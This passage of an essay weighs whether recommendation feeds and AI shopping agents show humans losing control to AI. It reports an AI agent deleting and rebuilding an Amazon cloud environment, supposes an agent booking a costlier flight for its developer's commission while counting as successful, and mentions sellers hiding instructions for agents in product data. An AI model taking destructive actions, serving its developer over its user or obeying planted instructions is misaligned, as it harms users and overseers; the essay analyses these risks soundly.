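Chin and colleagues' definition also explains why many users have lost very little. They stress that control depends on whose goal is at stake and how important it is, and that people often lose control of a minor goal without losing control of a major one. For example, a truck driver who skids on a wet road may still deliver the goods. Similarly, a man who wants to relax for twenty minutes can do so with a feed he has no power over.

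Feeds can be a real example of lost control even though they are narrow, but their narrowness limits what we can predict from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technology because it could replace human thinking in almost every role. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Recommenders are similar to those machines because they took over sorting posts and left people to do nearly everything else. They therefore cannot show what would happen if people had no other roles to move on to.

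Operators can also change recommenders or switch them off, and Facebook could have reduced the reach of divisive posts in Myanmar years before it did. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that an off switch is of little use if the consequences of using it are too severe. Their example is the power grid, which engineers could shut down tomorrow, but only by causing enormous harm.

Society could do without recommendation algorithms far more easily than the power grid. If every platform went back to chronological order tonight, companies would lose a great deal of money and many people would be bored, but hospitals would stay open. It is reassuring that Facebook could change its software, but the company often chose not to. An executive who would not give up some engagement to make a feed less divisive might be even less willing to switch off a system that ran the whole business.

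### Companies, editors and machines

Facebook's unwillingness to act suggests another objection, that feeds illustrate the power of companies rather than machines. Executives chose engagement as the goal and kept it when staff warned them about its effects. Talk of humanity losing to AI could even help these executives by shifting blame away from them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* describes a patchwork of automated systems and human decisions that selects posts, mostly on platforms that a few dominant companies own.

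The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar division in AI generally. They judged users and the public most vulnerable to its risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments and other bodies that set the rules.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people. But they add that this group might then hand much of its power to AI systems, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. A company could then own a system that it no longer directed. This possibility is coherent, and Meta's use of AI agents to test ranking changes is a small step towards it. But Meta's managers still set the goals and can reverse the results, so for now the objection is mostly right about feeds. If the trouble comes from a company's goals, as the objection implies,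 a law that binds all its competitors can help, and nobody has to solve the harder problem of controlling a machine that its owners cannot control.

Sceptics also point out that newspaper editors and heads of television channels chose what millions of people would see long before there were feeds.

AI still differs from earlier technologies and from human advisers. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier technologies, such as the printing press, still depended on people to create and spread ideas. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that people can question a doctor's or lawyer's advice and hold the adviser responsible, which they can rarely do with an AI system. The contrast is weaker for the press, since no reader could demand a different front page. But a person could sue a newspaper for printing a libel about her, whereas Section 230 generally protects an American platform that carries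 the same words.

Others have long chosen what people see, so feeds are not evidence that people have suddenly given up control. Feeds are new in that nobody at the company makes the individual selections or can fully explain them.

### From recommending to acting

A feed leaves the final decision to the user, who can always skip a video. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, can make that decision too. A person can ask an agent to find the cheapest nonstop flight to Tokyo and book a hotel, and it may compare the options and pay without showing her any of them.

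*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by five researchers at Spotify, proposes a "delegation spectrum" for recommenders, which runs from choices an agent could make alone to choices a person should make herself. A choice is easier to delegate if the person can state her preferences in advance, if software can check whether the result meets them, and if a mistake would be minor or reversible. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

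| Choice | Can she state her preferences? | Can software check the result? | Stakes | Suitability for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Booking a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Picking a family's health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| A morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
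| What to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Planning a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the one for health insurance looks too high. Health insurance has the same scores as the news briefing except for its higher stakes, which should make it less suitable for delegation.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate choosing what to watch as poorly suited to delegation, because people often don't know what they want until they see it and software can't tell whether they enjoyed it. Yet TikTok's users let software make this choice hundreds of times a day. The risk is small, because they judge each video within seconds and lose almost nothing on a bad one. Still, their behavior suggests that the spectrum is a better guide to what people can safely delegate than to what they will delegate. If convenience matters most, people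 may let agents choose their insurance long before agents are good at it.

Agents could pursue the right aim better than feeds do. A feed has to infer from a user's clicks what she wants, whereas an agent can follow a stated request, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues want developers to judge agents by whether they complete the task. For simple purchases, this would remove much of the problem with using engagement as the measure.

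An AI agent can meet a user's request and still choose badly for her. Suppose a traveller asks for a nonstop flight under $500, and the three available cost $420, $455 and $490. The agent books the $490 flight because that airline pays the agent's developer a commission. A simple check would count the booking as a success because it meets the request. The traveller has paid $70 more than she needed to, and she won't know unless she looks up the other fares herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how a choice compares with the available alternatives.

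Commercial pressure would carry over from feeds to agents. Advertisements meant to catch a person's eye lose much of their value if only software sees them, so sellers will compete to influence the agent instead. The researchers expect some to exaggerate the product data that agents read, or to hide instructions in it that a language model might follow. People who post on social media have long adapted to the ranking in a similar way, but an agent misled this way spends its user's money.

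Mistakes also become more serious and harder to notice. A recommender gets a reaction every few seconds, so it can quickly correct a bad guess. An agent that buys printer paper once a month gets far less feedback, and much of it comes after the money is spent. Agents with broad permissions can do even more damage. Chin and colleagues cite a case from December 2025 in which an AI agent deleted and rebuilt the environment behind one of Amazon's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. A recommender could not have made that mistake because it only outputs a list.

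Agents might also make people's choices more alike. Feeds show different videos to different people, but if millions of people ask the same agent for the best earbuds under $250, it may buy most of them the same pair. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to earlier work showing that when many people rely on one algorithm, they can end up worse off as a group even if it improves each individual decision. They don't think this is inevitable, since people ask for different things and may use different systems.

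Some evidence from outside social media suggests that people who depend on AI can lose skills as well as habits. Chin and colleagues cite research in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. They also describe the payment company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and reduced its staff. Klarna later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. It could do so because people who knew how to do the work were still available. Reversal would be harder in an occupation that had stopped training newcomers.

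Oberman's model shows most clearly how software's influence changes when it can act. An adviser that can only talk has influence only to the extent that people follow its advice, and building that influence may take many rounds. An agent with permission to buy has, for that task, the same power from the first day as an adviser whom the user always obeys.

Asking the user to approve every purchase would restore the last step in theory, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that a person with little time or information may approve whatever the machine proposes. Oberman finds a similar weakness in safeguards that check an adviser's messages one at a time, and gets better results from a limit on the adviser's total influence that nothing in the conversation can raise. For a shopping agent, the nearest equivalent might be a monthly spending limit at the user's bank. The limit would still work after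 the user stopped reading the agent's explanations, though it would not make the agent choose well or recover money already spent.
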